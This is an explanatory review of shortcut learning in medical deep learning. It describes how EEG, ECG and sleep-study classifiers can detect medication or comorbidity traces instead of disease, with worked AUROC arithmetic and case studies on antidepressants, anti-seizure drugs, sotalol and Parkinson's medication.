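# Shortcut learning from medication and comorbidity in medical deep learning

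## How a model can predict a disease without detecting it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to learn any pattern that predicts the right answer in their training data, whether or not it is related to what they are meant to recognise. In medicine, the pattern often comes from something that accompanies the disease. Unlike healthy volunteers, most people with Parkinson's disease or depression take drugs for their condition, many have a second illness, and those in research datasets have usually passed through a clinic first. Several of these differences change the electrical activity of the brain or heart, so a model meant to recognise the disease from a recording of that activity can score well by recognising the drug instead.

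The target condition is the disease a model is meant to detect. A clinical confound is a drug effect, a comorbidity (another illness in the same patient) or some other clinical fact that is correlated with the target condition in the data and leaves its own trace in the recording. A shortcut is a pattern other than the target condition that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. A clinical confound becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it, and much of the difficulty in this field is showing that it does.

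### Recordings, labels and scores

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An electrocardiogram (ECG) does the same for the heart, through electrodes on the chest and limbs. Polysomnography records brain, eye, muscle, heart and breathing signals together overnight. Sleep clinics use it mainly to find sleep-disordered breathing, which means repeated pauses or reductions in breathing during sleep, most often from obstructive sleep apnoea. A computer receives all of these recordings as tables of numbers. Two seconds of EEG from 19 electrodes, at 250 measurements a second, make a table of 9,500 numbers.

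A deep network is a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, between the recording and the output. Training usually starts with recordings that each carry a label, such as a confirmed diagnosis. The network produces a score for each recording, and the training procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression, generally use features that a researcher has chosen and computed beforehand, while a deep network finds its own features in the raw signal. The procedure does not distinguish a pattern that the disease causes from one that merely accompanies it, because using either can reduce the error. Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye (2026) give an invented example in *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*.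 Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm with several defining signs on the ECG. If many of the training examples happen to have a heart rate near 88 beats per minute, the network may treat that rate as the defining sign and then miss patients with atrial fibrillation whose heart rate is faster or slower.

Researchers usually summarise a model's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a random case (a person with the target condition) above a random control (a person without it); 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One way to compute it is to compare every case with every control, award one point if the case has the higher score and half a point for a tie, and take the average. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) sets out this formula, which goes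 back to work by Bamber in 1975. Because the average is taken over the people in the test set, the same model can have a different AUROC on a different group of cases.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, define shortcut learning as the use of correlations that predict the label in training but are not causally related to the task. They also list other names used in the machine-learning literature, including spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans behaviour" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture). The tendency is well established, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos and colleagues, documented it in neural networks well beyond medicine.

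An attribute such as a drug can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and can be detected from the recording. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, call these properties utility and detectability and use them to screen image datasets before anyone trains a diagnostic model. A follow-up, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), treats attributes that are high on both as the first candidates for closer testing. It presents them as hypotheses because a given model may not use a shortcut that is available in the dataset.

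*PhysioTRACE* (2026) shows that EEG classifiers can learn to rely on a cue unrelated to disease when the training data link it to the diagnosis. Every EEG voltage is measured relative to a reference, and the same recording can be expressed with different references without changing the patient or the diagnosis. The experimenters trained one set of classifiers on data where a particular reference went with abnormal recordings, and a control set on data where the reference was unrelated to the diagnosis. As they weakened and then reversed the association in the test data, the first set got steadily worse, while the control set was unaffected. The cue was technical and the experimenters created the association deliberately, so the experiment shows that classifiers can learn this kind of shortcut but doesn't measure how often they do so in clinical data.

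### The causal routes from disease to signal

To identify shortcuts, one has to ask how each pattern got into the recording, because correlations alone do not distinguish shortcuts from other cues. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) urged this approach for medical imaging in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Patterns get into brain, heart and sleep recordings by four main routes.

Ideally, a model predicts a disease from changes that the disease directly causes in the signal. Alzheimer's disease, for example, tends to slow and weaken the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, and an expert panel has named this change a candidate marker.

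The treatment route is longer, running from disease to diagnosis to drug to signal. A doctor's diagnosis of Parkinson's disease leads to both the label in the dataset and the prescription, so drug use can track the label more closely than the disease itself does. For example, someone with early, undiagnosed disease takes no drug for it and may well be labelled a control.

A model can also predict a disease through shared causes. Age, smoking or obesity can produce both the target condition and a comorbidity that leaves its own trace. In *Correct deconfounding enables causal machine learning for precision medicine and beyond*, Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) show how strong the effect of a shared cause can be. They predicted people's hand grip strength from the volume of grey matter on brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model explained 40% of the variation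 in grip strength, but only 3% after they removed the contribution of sex. Men have on average both larger brains and stronger hands, so most of the apparent link between brain and grip came from the model distinguishing men from women.

The last route is selection, which needs no causal link between the two conditions. Suppose that in a population of 1,000 people, 100 have sleep apnoea and 100 have insomnia, independently, so that 10 have both. A sleep clinic records the 190 people with at least one of the two. Of the 100 with apnoea, 10 have insomnia. All 90 without apnoea have insomnia, since the clinic would not have recorded them otherwise. In the clinic's data, any sign of insomnia is therefore strong evidence against apnoea, and a network trained on those data can use it, although the same sign carries no information about apnoea in the general population. Referral habits can produce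 subtler versions. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of ultrasound referral policies that differ between places, so that patients are scanned at different stages of the disease depending on where they live.

### Why a drug for the disease is not strictly a confounder

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of the two variables being studied. Age confounds the relation between a disease and the EEG if it affects both. A mediator is an effect of one variable and a cause of the other. A drug that doctors prescribe for the disease is a mediator, because the disease leads to the prescription and the drug changes the EEG. The broader term "clinical confound" covers both, because both give a network patterns that correlate with the label.

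Komeyer and colleagues point out that a confounder, a mediator and a common effect can all produce the same correlations, so telling them apart requires medical knowledge. A variable's role can also differ from person to person. For example, the same tablet is a mediator in a patient who takes it for the target condition, but not in a control who takes it for migraine.

If the drug is a confounder, correcting for it removes an association that the disease did not produce, but if it is a mediator, correcting for it removes the part of the disease's real effect that comes through treatment. The choice of adjustment variables can therefore change the result of a clinical study. *Using causal frameworks to reduce bias in observational TB research* estimates the effect of HIV infection on the chance that treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis succeeds. With variables chosen on causal grounds,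 patients with HIV had a 31% lower probability of success. The estimate shrank to 20 or 22% with variables chosen by statistical rules, among them anaemia and low body weight, which HIV itself can cause. The confidence intervals overlap widely and the statistical models had other faults, but theory predicts a change in this direction.

An early-detection model should exclude the drug's contribution, because its users want to know the disease's direct effect on the signal, before any treatment. But if something else influences both who takes the drug and the recording, holding the drug fixed creates a new false association. For example, some people without the target condition may take the drug because they sleep badly, and bad sleep may change the EEG. Among people who take the drug, the controls would then be mostly bad sleepers and the cases would not, so a network that can no longer separate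 the groups by the drug may separate them by sleep.

### A worked example

Suppose we have 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, and that 80% of the cases take a certain drug, while 10% of the controls take it for some other reason. Suppose also that the drug leaves a perfectly readable trace in the recording, and that a model responds only to this trace, scoring people on the drug 1 and everyone else 0.

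| | On the drug (score 1) | Not on the drug (score 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | 800 | 200 |
| 1,000 controls | 100 | 900 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of cases it flags, is 80%, and its specificity, the share of controls it does not flag, is 90%. To calculate the AUROC, we compare each case with each control, which gives a million pairs. In 720,000 pairs (800 × 900), only the case is on the drug, so the case scores higher. In 20,000 pairs (200 × 100), only the control is on the drug, so the control scores higher. The remaining 260,000 pairs are ties and count half. The AUROC is therefore (720,000 + 130,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.85. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms, and this model has a single point between the curve's two corners. If we join the points with straight lines, as *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes for empirical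 curves, the area under them is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is also 0.85.

That figure would look respectable in a publication. Gerlt and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for a well-known Mayo Clinic network that identifies people with intermittent atrial fibrillation from an ECG taken while the heart is beating normally. They also report that the network's AUROC was near 0.62 in one population study, though such a drop can have many causes besides a shortcut.

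The drug-reading model fails at early detection, where the people it has to find are treatment-naive, meaning they have never been treated for the target condition. None of them takes the drug, so the model gives every case a score of 0. If the controls are also off the drug, every case-control pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. With the original controls, 100 of whom take the drug, the AUROC is 0.45, slightly worse than chance, because the model flags only healthy people. Sensitivity falls from 80% to zero even though the model has not changed. A stratified evaluation, which measures performance separately in treated and untreated people, would reveal this failure, and reweighting the same 2,000 people during training would make the drug a weaker cue.

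Whether relying on the drug cue is a fault depends on what the model is for. A neurologist following a patient with a known diagnosis may want to learn from a home recording whether the last dose is still working, and the trace of the drug is then what the model should measure. A hospital could also use the cue to find already diagnosed patients in an archive of old recordings, at least until prescribing habits change. But a model that detects only the drug would fail to identify which of several treated people has the disease, just as it failed among untreated people.

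Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious, largely because they have different intended uses in mind. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found four working standards: a model should use correlations that are relevant to the task, that carry over to new data, that a human would use, or that do no social harm. If the task is to detect the disease, the drug trace fails the relevance standard, though it easily carries over to new data from the same clinic. Jones and Glocker conclude that removing a bias requires someone with knowledge of the field to decide which pathways a model may use, because every correction method assumes some choice of pathways. They also prove, for attributes such as sex or race, that removing the information from a model cannot help when the test data follow the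 same distribution as the training data. The same intuition applies to drugs. As long as the test patients take the drug as often as the training patients did, a model that ignores it loses useful information and will rank lower on a conventional benchmark.

### Two early cases

The best-known example of a model relying on signs of treatment to predict a disease comes from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a deep network that reproduced a prominent earlier model for a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax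 cases it had missed had no drain. He then marked the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The patients without a drain are the ones who most need a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

These figures suggest that the network relied on the drain, but they don't quite show it. Cases with drains might be easier for other reasons, such as more reliable labels, and 0.77 is well above chance, so the network had also learned something about the lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provided better evidence five years later. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax models performed differently in men and women, who also have drains at different rates in these datasets. The paper compared models on data with the natural distribution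 of drains and on data balanced for them. The gap between the sexes was significant in the natural data but not in the balanced data, which is hard to explain unless the models were using the drains. Positive labels on patients who have already been treated remain a problem, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites them as a reason for repeating its main test on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

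The other, older case involves a comorbidity. In the mid-1990s an American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. One of the methods, which produced readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to recommend home treatment would have deprived asthmatics of the care that lowered their risk.

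Retellings of this story can easily confuse the models shown to rely on asthma with those only presumed to. The rule learner and a logistic regression were shown to have learned that asthma lowers risk, as was the readable additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to data on 14,199 patients two decades later. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, small by today's standards. Its researchers assumed these had learned the same pattern but could not look inside them to check. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, although on one dataset its AUROC was 0.77 against 0.86 for the network. They worried less about asthma, which they knew how to correct for, than about similar patterns that nobody had spotted.

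In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as a good one for a health insurer, which needs to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive. But the model needs repair before clinicians use it to guide treatment.

### A separate fault: the same person in training and test data

Many suspiciously good results in this field have a simpler explanation, which is data leakage. Researchers commonly cut one person's recording into hundreds of short segments and treat each as a separate example. If they then split the segments at random, the same people appear in both the training and the test data. Segments from one person resemble each other, so a network can score well by recognising the person and recalling the label.

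*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024) reports a test of a published deep network on recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8% when segments of the recordings were split at random between the training and test sets, but fell to 53.0%, no better than chance, when all of a person's segments were kept in the same set. Of 63 published deep-learning studies of EEG that the same team examined, only 17 had clearly avoided putting segments from the same person in both sets.

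In *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) shuffled the diagnoses between people, so that each person had a consistent label unrelated to their health. When the same people appeared in both training and test data, a deep network's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 97.6% to 97.1% on a dementia EEG dataset and from 99.9% to 99.7% on an ECG dataset. A larger dataset reduced the problem only partly. On an ECG collection of more than 17,000 people, the network still scored 71% with shuffled labels, above the 60% it reached with true labels when no one appeared in both training and test data.

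Keeping each person's data in either the training set or the test set remedies leakage, but it does not remove a clinical confound. In the worked example, the AUROC stays at 0.85 on new patients because they take the same drug for the same disease. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) describes the same structure in emotion recognition. The emotion label depends entirely on which video a person is watching, so a network can learn to recognise the videos, and testing it on new people who watch the same videos will not reveal this.

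Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, encountered both problems in one small dataset on chronic stress. An earlier evaluation, with the same people in the training and test data, had reported an accuracy of up to 0.90. When no person appeared in both sets, Lin and colleagues got between 0.43 and 0.50 from three large pretrained networks and five simpler methods. They add that even a high score under this stricter split could have reflected a true marker of the condition, stable bodily traits that happened to correlate with the label in that group, or both.

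## How medicines change the recordings, and how well networks can read them

For more than forty years, researchers have measured how drugs change the EEG, mostly to learn how the drugs work. They usually measure power, the strength of the signal at each frequency. Delta waves are the slowest, at about 1 to 4 cycles a second (hertz), followed by theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12), beta (about 13 to 30) and gamma (above 30). Alpha is prominent in a relaxed person with closed eyes, and delta in deep sleep. A night's sleep alternates between rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage of most vivid dreams, and non-REM sleep, whose deepest stage is slow-wave sleep.

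*Brainwaves under medication* (Szponar, Dzianok and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of drug classes in waking patients, covering 24,366 recordings from two psychiatric hospitals in Warsaw. For each class, it compares patients who took the drug with patients of similar age, sex and diagnosis who took other drugs, and separately with patients who took no psychiatric drug. Matching on diagnosis matters because comparing treated patients with healthy people would mix the effects of the drug with those of the illness. Some differences between the groups remain, because the hospital records lacked doses and the severity of the illness, and about 7,000 patients took drugs from more than one class.

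### Antidepressants

Antidepressants show most clearly in sleep recordings. Steiger and Pawlowski (2019), in *Depression and Sleep*, report that most antidepressants delay the first period of REM sleep and shorten REM sleep overall. They do so in healthy volunteers as well as in patients, so the change does not depend on having depression. The most common types, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) and serotonin and norepinephrine reuptake inhibitors (SNRIs), stop nerve cells from taking serotonin back up after releasing it, so more of it stays between the cells. According to *Association of Sleep Architecture and Physiology with Depressive Disorder and Antidepressants Treatment*, this extra serotonin is presumably the main reason REM sleep changes.

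A few antidepressants are exceptions. *Effects of Antidepressants on Sleep*, an overview by Wichniak and colleagues (2017), reports that mirtazapine and trazodone, which act largely by blocking receptors, leave REM sleep unchanged. Bupropion, which acts on norepinephrine and dopamine, has little consistent effect on it.

*Association between psychotropic medication and sleep microstructure* (Hartmann, Parrino and colleagues, 2023) compared overnight recordings of 3,038 older Americans who took an SSRI, a benzodiazepine or no psychiatric drug. The recordings came from two community studies, one of men and one of women. Men on an SSRI typically reached REM sleep after 124 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for men on no psychiatric drug. Women on an SSRI had less REM sleep than women on no psychiatric drug, and their legs twitched 54.7 times an hour, compared with 18.4.

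However, late REM sleep is also associated with factors other than antidepressants. In recordings from the same study of men, Ujma and Bódizs (2024), in *Sleep alterations as a function of 88 health indicators*, found later REM sleep with 31 of the 88 illnesses, drugs and habits they considered. SSRI use had the strongest correlation, at a modest 0.27. A network that responds to late REM sleep may therefore be responding to any of several conditions or drugs.

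Antidepressants can still affect a sleep recording after the patient stops taking them. Steiger and Pawlowski describe a rebound after withdrawal, in which REM sleep comes earlier and lasts longer than it did before treatment. After two weeks of treatment, the rebound was still present a week after the last dose. A patient who pauses an antidepressant for a few days before a sleep study may therefore show the opposite of the drug's usual effect. Antidepressants can also leave muscles active during REM sleep. El Ahdab, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) investigated this effect in 1,474 sleep studies in *Antidepressant medications have differential effects on REM sleep without atonia*.

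SSRIs have a weaker effect on the waking EEG. Szponar and colleagues found no overall shift in power, only a change in coherence, which measures how closely the signals at two electrodes vary together. Coherence was higher at gamma frequencies and mostly lower at beta frequencies.

### Benzodiazepines

Benzodiazepines such as diazepam relieve anxiety and bring on sleep. They bind to the GABA-A receptor, through which nerve cells inhibit one another, and make each inhibitory signal larger or longer. One proposed explanation for the extra beta activity is that this stronger inhibition makes the main cells of the cortex fire more synchronously. *Diazepam induced sleep spindle increase correlates with cognitive recovery in a child* documents the effect in one child with a severe form of epilepsy, whose beta power rose during both wakefulness and sleep after a high dose of diazepam.

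In the Warsaw data, patients on benzodiazepines had more beta power and less theta, alpha and gamma power than comparable patients on other drugs, but the groups overlapped a great deal. Szponar and colleagues condensed 75,132 measurements per recording into 1,560 uncorrelated combinations, called principal components. On the component that differed most, the two groups' averages were 0.34 standard deviations apart.

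If the values in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread and their averages differ by *d* standard deviations, a classifier using that measurement alone has an AUROC of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *d* = 0.34, the AUROC is just under 0.60, not far from chance. A model can do better by combining several weak cues. The four strongest components had differences of 0.34, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.16. If they vary independently within each group, the combined difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.51, which gives an AUROC of 0.64.

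Benzodiazepines also change the fine structure of sleep. Hartmann and colleagues found more power between 12 and 15 hertz in men and women who took them. Sleep spindles, short bursts typical of non-REM sleep, fall in this range. The men on benzodiazepines also had 5.5 slow, high-amplitude bursts per hour of non-REM sleep, compared with 16.0 in men on no psychiatric drug. A deep network marked these slow bursts automatically. They are part of the cyclic alternating pattern, in which brief activations alternate with quieter stretches of less than a minute.

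Benzodiazepines are expected to reduce slow-wave sleep, but the reduction in these data was not statistically significant when measured by conventional sleep stages. The drugs' effect was clearer in the detailed signal, which is what a deep network receives, than in the stages that a sleep report gives. Hartmann and colleagues did not know the doses or why people took the drugs, which is an important weakness in the comparison. Men on benzodiazepines also had fewer breathing disturbances, 7.2 an hour against 12.7, perhaps because doctors hesitate to give sedatives to people with sleep apnoea.

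### Antipsychotics and anti-seizure drugs

Antipsychotics and many anti-seizure drugs slow the waking EEG, shifting power from the faster frequencies towards theta and the slow end of alpha. Antipsychotics do this mainly by blocking dopamine receptors. The effect also occurs in people without a psychiatric illness. Bewernitz and Derendorf (2012), in *Electroencephalogram-based pharmacodynamic measures*, describe an experiment in which healthy young men had more delta and theta power at every electrode after risperidone than after a placebo.

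Clozapine, which doctors use when other antipsychotics have failed, has a particularly strong effect on the EEG. In *Clozapine Augments Delta, Theta, and Right Frontal EEG Alpha Power*, MacCrimmon, Brunet and colleagues (2012) recorded 64 people with chronic schizophrenia before and during clozapine treatment. Delta and theta power rose over the whole head, even though the patients were already taking other antipsychotics at the first recording. In *Clozapine‐induced slowing in quantitative EEG*, Sawagashira, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) note that clozapine produces EEG abnormalities in more than half of patients, while fewer than 5% have obvious seizures. A model trained to detect abnormal EEGs could therefore flag many people on clozapine who do not have epilepsy.

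Szponar and colleagues found slowing with both older ("typical") and newer ("atypical") antipsychotics. Signal complexity, a measure of irregularity, mostly rose with typical drugs and fell with atypical ones, so antipsychotics do not all give a network the same cue. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how beta power changes.

Most of the common anti-seizure drugs block the sodium channels that nerve cells need to fire in rapid bursts. In the Warsaw data, patients on these sodium channel blockers had more theta power and less fast alpha and beta power. Drugs that act on calcium channels showed no significant effect, but only 303 patients took them. Alzheimer's disease also slows the alpha rhythm, so a slow rhythm alone does not distinguish dementia from treatment with a sodium channel blocker.

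### Heart drugs

Each heartbeat produces a small bump on the ECG as the upper chambers contract, a sharp spike as the lower chambers contract, and a broader wave called the T wave as the lower chambers reset electrically. The QT interval runs from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave.

Beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for heart failure, irregular rhythms and high blood pressure, reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart. This slows the heartbeat and can lengthen the delay between the bump and the spike. Digoxin, an older drug for heart failure and atrial fibrillation, blocks a pump that moves sodium out of cells and potassium in. Even at ordinary doses, it often makes the stretch between the spike and the T wave sag, and it tends to shorten the QT interval.

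Other drugs lengthen the QT interval. Sotalol slows the heart as other beta-blockers do, but it also blocks IKr, a potassium current that helps the heart muscle reset after each beat. This makes the reset take longer and raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm called torsades de pointes. Inherited long QT syndrome lengthens the same interval, so sotalol's main effect on the recording resembles that of the disease. *IKrNet* (Fall, Granese and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that exploited this resemblance by using a network trained to detect sotalol to help recognise the syndrome.

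### Models trained to detect the drug

To test directly whether a network can recognise a drug from one person's recording, researchers can train it with the drug as the label. Success shows that the drug leaves a trace a network can detect, but not that a network trained to detect a disease uses that trace.

In *Deep learning and feature based medication classifications from EEG*, Nahmias, Civillico and Kontson (2020) tested whether models could classify EEG recordings by medication, using two anti-seizure drugs, phenytoin and levetiracetam. They took recordings from the Temple University Hospital EEG collection, whose clinical notes list each patient's medicines, and excluded patients taking more than one. Each model received five minutes of EEG from 19 electrodes. Four models were neural networks that used the signal itself, and three were simpler classifiers that used 570 computed features.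 They analysed normal and abnormal recordings separately so that a model could not succeed merely by detecting visible signs of epilepsy. The groups in each comparison were the same size, so chance accuracy was 50%.

| Comparison | Type of EEG | Recordings | Best neural network | Best simpler classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenytoin or no medication | Normal | 358 | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Phenytoin or no medication | Abnormal | 640 | 68.6% | 70.8% |
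| Levetiracetam or no medication | Normal | 350 | 62.9% | 57.7%* |
| Levetiracetam or no medication | Abnormal | 528 | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Phenytoin or levetiracetam | Normal | 350 | 55.6%* | 58.5%* |
| Phenytoin or levetiracetam | Abnormal | 528 | 60.2%* | 64.2% |

*Accuracy on test data. An asterisk marks results that did not differ significantly (P < 0.01) from those of the same model trained on random labels.*

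The accuracies were modest, and deep networks had no general advantage. Two of the four networks, including EEGNet, which was designed for EEG, did no better than chance on any comparison. The comparisons with unmedicated patients are hard to interpret, because people on an anti-seizure drug are more likely to have epilepsy than people on no medication, even if both have a normal-looking EEG. Comparing the two drugs with each other largely avoids this problem, and the best accuracy in that comparison was 64.2%. That result may partly reflect age, since the levetiracetam group was about seven years older on average.

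There may also be leakage, because the sample sizes match the paper's counts of recordings rather than people, and some people had several recordings. These results are weak evidence that a network can distinguish one anti-seizure drug from another, and better evidence that it can distinguish treated patients from untreated ones, though the drugs may not be the reason it can.

The evidence for antidepressants is much stronger. In *Transformer Model Detects Antidepressant Use from a Single Night of Sleep*, Mirzazadeh, Cadavid and colleagues (2025) wanted to check remotely whether patients were taking their tablets, so they were looking for the drug's trace. They combined six datasets with 62,606 nights of sleep from more than 20,000 people, of whom 1,842 took an antidepressant. More than half of the nights (37,815) came from just 145 people with a sensor at home.

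The model's only input is breathing, which a belt, a nasal tube or a radio sensor in the bedroom can record. A transformer (a deep network that relates every part of a sequence to every other part) first learned to reconstruct the frequency content of the sleeper's EEG from the breathing signal. The experimenters then froze this network and trained a second one to predict antidepressant use from the first network's internal representation. They put all of each person's recordings in either the training or the test data, and averaged each person's scores if they had several nights.

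The network's AUROC averaged 0.84 across the six datasets and was 0.87 on the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort, which the experimenters had kept out of training. Random forests, which are simpler classifiers, averaged 0.75 with measures of sleep stages and 0.77 with EEG power as well. The delay before REM sleep explains much of the random forests' success. It differed by 0.88 standard deviations between antidepressant users and controls, which by the formula above corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73. The deep network apparently found further information in the breathing signal. Its scores rose with the delay before REM sleep among antidepressant users, but the correlation was only 0.44.

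Performance depended strongly on the drug. Among people who took a single antidepressant, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93 for all five SSRIs. For the SNRIs, it was 0.95 for venlafaxine and 0.99 for duloxetine, though only ten people took duloxetine. It was lower for the tricyclics imipramine (0.81) and nortriptyline (0.76), and lower still for mirtazapine (0.72) and bupropion (0.61). This order roughly follows the drugs' known effects on REM sleep, which suggests that the network was detecting the drugs and not just the illness. If it had detected only depression, it should have done about as well for bupropion as for an SSRI, unless people who take bupropion differ in other ways. Mirtazapine is harder to explain, because it barely affects REM sleep but the network still detected it better than chance.

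The results by dose are consistent with this. In the home dataset, which recorded doses, the model's scores were higher for people at or above the standard dose than for people below it. This would also happen if sicker patients took more of the drug and slept differently because of their illness. The experimenters also followed four people who started an antidepressant, stopped one or took one irregularly, and the scores changed with the treatment, often over several weeks. Following the same person removes stable differences between people, but there were only four cases, they were selected, and a patient's depression may improve over the same weeks.

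Mirzazadeh and colleagues also tested whether other drugs raised the model's scores. People on benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, anti-seizure drugs, sleeping pills or anticholinergics (drugs that block acetylcholine and can also suppress REM sleep) scored significantly lower than people on antidepressants, but still higher than people on no psychiatric drug. People on benzodiazepines and antipsychotics scored closest to those on antidepressants. The model separates antidepressants from the other drug classes on average, but a threshold low enough to catch most antidepressant users would probably also catch some people on other drugs.

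Sleep apnoea could also cause errors, because the model works from breathing. The experimenters grouped people by the number of breathing pauses and reductions per hour: fewer than 5 (normal), 5 to 15 (mild), 15 to 30 (moderate) and more than 30 (severe). Scores for people on SSRIs and SNRIs did not change significantly with severity. Among people on tricyclics, scores were lower in those with apnoea, but with mild or moderate apnoea they were still well above the scores of people on no antidepressant. These comparisons use average scores, so they do not establish that the AUROC stays the same as apnoea gets worse.

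The main limitation, which Mirzazadeh and colleagues acknowledge, is that depression and anxiety themselves alter sleep, and the datasets had too little diagnostic information to separate the effects of the drug from those of the illness it treats.

The ECG experiment by Fall and colleagues avoids this limitation because all its participants were healthy. The 990 volunteers took a single 80 mg dose of sotalol while wearing a portable heart monitor. The recordings began an hour or two before the dose and continued for up to five hours after it, with an exercise test in each period. A deep network, IKrNet, classified ten-second ECG segments as recorded before or after the dose. Its accuracy was 94.0% on ordinary recordings and 97.9% on clean ones hand-picked by cardiologists.

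These figures are much higher than those for anti-seizure drugs in the EEG, and the recordings with and without the drug come from the same people. But the drug-free recordings all came first, so the time of day or tiredness after the first exercise test could have helped the network a little. Heart rate probably helped too, since sotalol lowers it. Errors were more common at high heart rates, though IKrNet still reached about 95% after the second exercise test.

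An older network in the same comparison had a more serious problem. It was trained on the hand-picked recordings, and when Fall and colleagues tested it on ordinary ones at several sampling rates, it reported sotalol in about half of the recordings from people who had not yet taken any. It classified only about 49% of these correctly, compared with more than 99% of those from a resting period after the dose. How well a network detects a drug can therefore depend heavily on its training recordings.

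*Abnormal local markers of sleep homeostasis in patients with focal epilepsy* (Ciliento, Sevak and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example of a disease and its treatment occurring together. The study compared 39 people with epilepsy and 48 healthy controls during sleep. All of the patients were taking anti-seizure drugs, and none of the controls took any medication. The study used statistical measures and simple classifiers, not a deep network, and the strongest local increase in theta power identified the patients with an AUROC of 0.84.

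Ciliento and colleagues accept that the drugs may have contributed to the difference, but doubt that they explain all of it, because the patients took different drugs and the changes appeared on both sides of the head. Neither reason is conclusive, since many anti-seizure drugs slow the EEG and a drug in the bloodstream reaches both sides of the brain. A better argument for the disease is that theta power was 45 to 48% higher over the temporal lobes, where most of these patients' seizures began, but only 16% higher along the midline. A network could be relying on the drugs' effects here, but nobody has shown this. The study had no untreated patients and no treated controls, so its recordings cannot be used to separate the effects of the drugs from those of the disease.

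## Parkinson's disease models and dopamine medication

In Parkinson's disease, nerve cells that release dopamine die, which causes slowness, stiffness and tremor. The main drug, levodopa, turns into dopamine in the brain, and much of its effect on movement wears off within hours. Researchers can therefore ask patients to skip their tablets overnight and record the same people with and without the drug, which was not possible in the epilepsy study.

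### The same patients on and off medication

*Beyond the Signal* (Kurbatskaya, Låder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medication affects models that detect Parkinson's from the EEG. The study combined two public datasets from the University of New Mexico (25 patients and 25 controls) and the University of California, San Diego (15 patients and 16 controls). At each centre, patients and controls were similar in age, sex and cognitive test scores. Every patient came twice, once on their usual medication and once after going without it for 15 hours in New Mexico or at least 12 hours in San Diego. Controls came once. During the recordings, everyone sat awake with their eyes open for one minute in New Mexico and three in San Diego.

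The models were simpler classifiers, not deep networks. Their input was 145 features per person, the share of the signal's power in each of five frequency bands at each of 29 electrodes. Kurbatskaya and colleagues trained on 70% of the people and tested on the rest. They tried four types of classifier, and the best in cross-validation was a support-vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups. They trained one on the patients' recordings on medication and another on the same patients' recordings off medication, using the same control recordings for both. They tested both on new patients on and off medication.

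| Patients in training | Patients in test | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On medication | On medication | 80.7% | 68.1% | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| On medication | Off medication | 76.0% | 58.6% | 92.1% | 0.75 |
| Off medication | Off medication | 55.8% | 50.2% | 60.9% | 0.56 |
| Off medication | On medication | 55.0% | 48.7% | 60.8% | 0.55 |

*Recall is another name for sensitivity.*

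The paper is slightly inconsistent about the last two rows. Its text gives accuracies of 56.2% and 55.3%, and its tables label both results as tests on medicated patients. The rows above follow the order of comparisons in the methods. The text also swaps the numbers of patients and controls. These slips do not affect the overall pattern.

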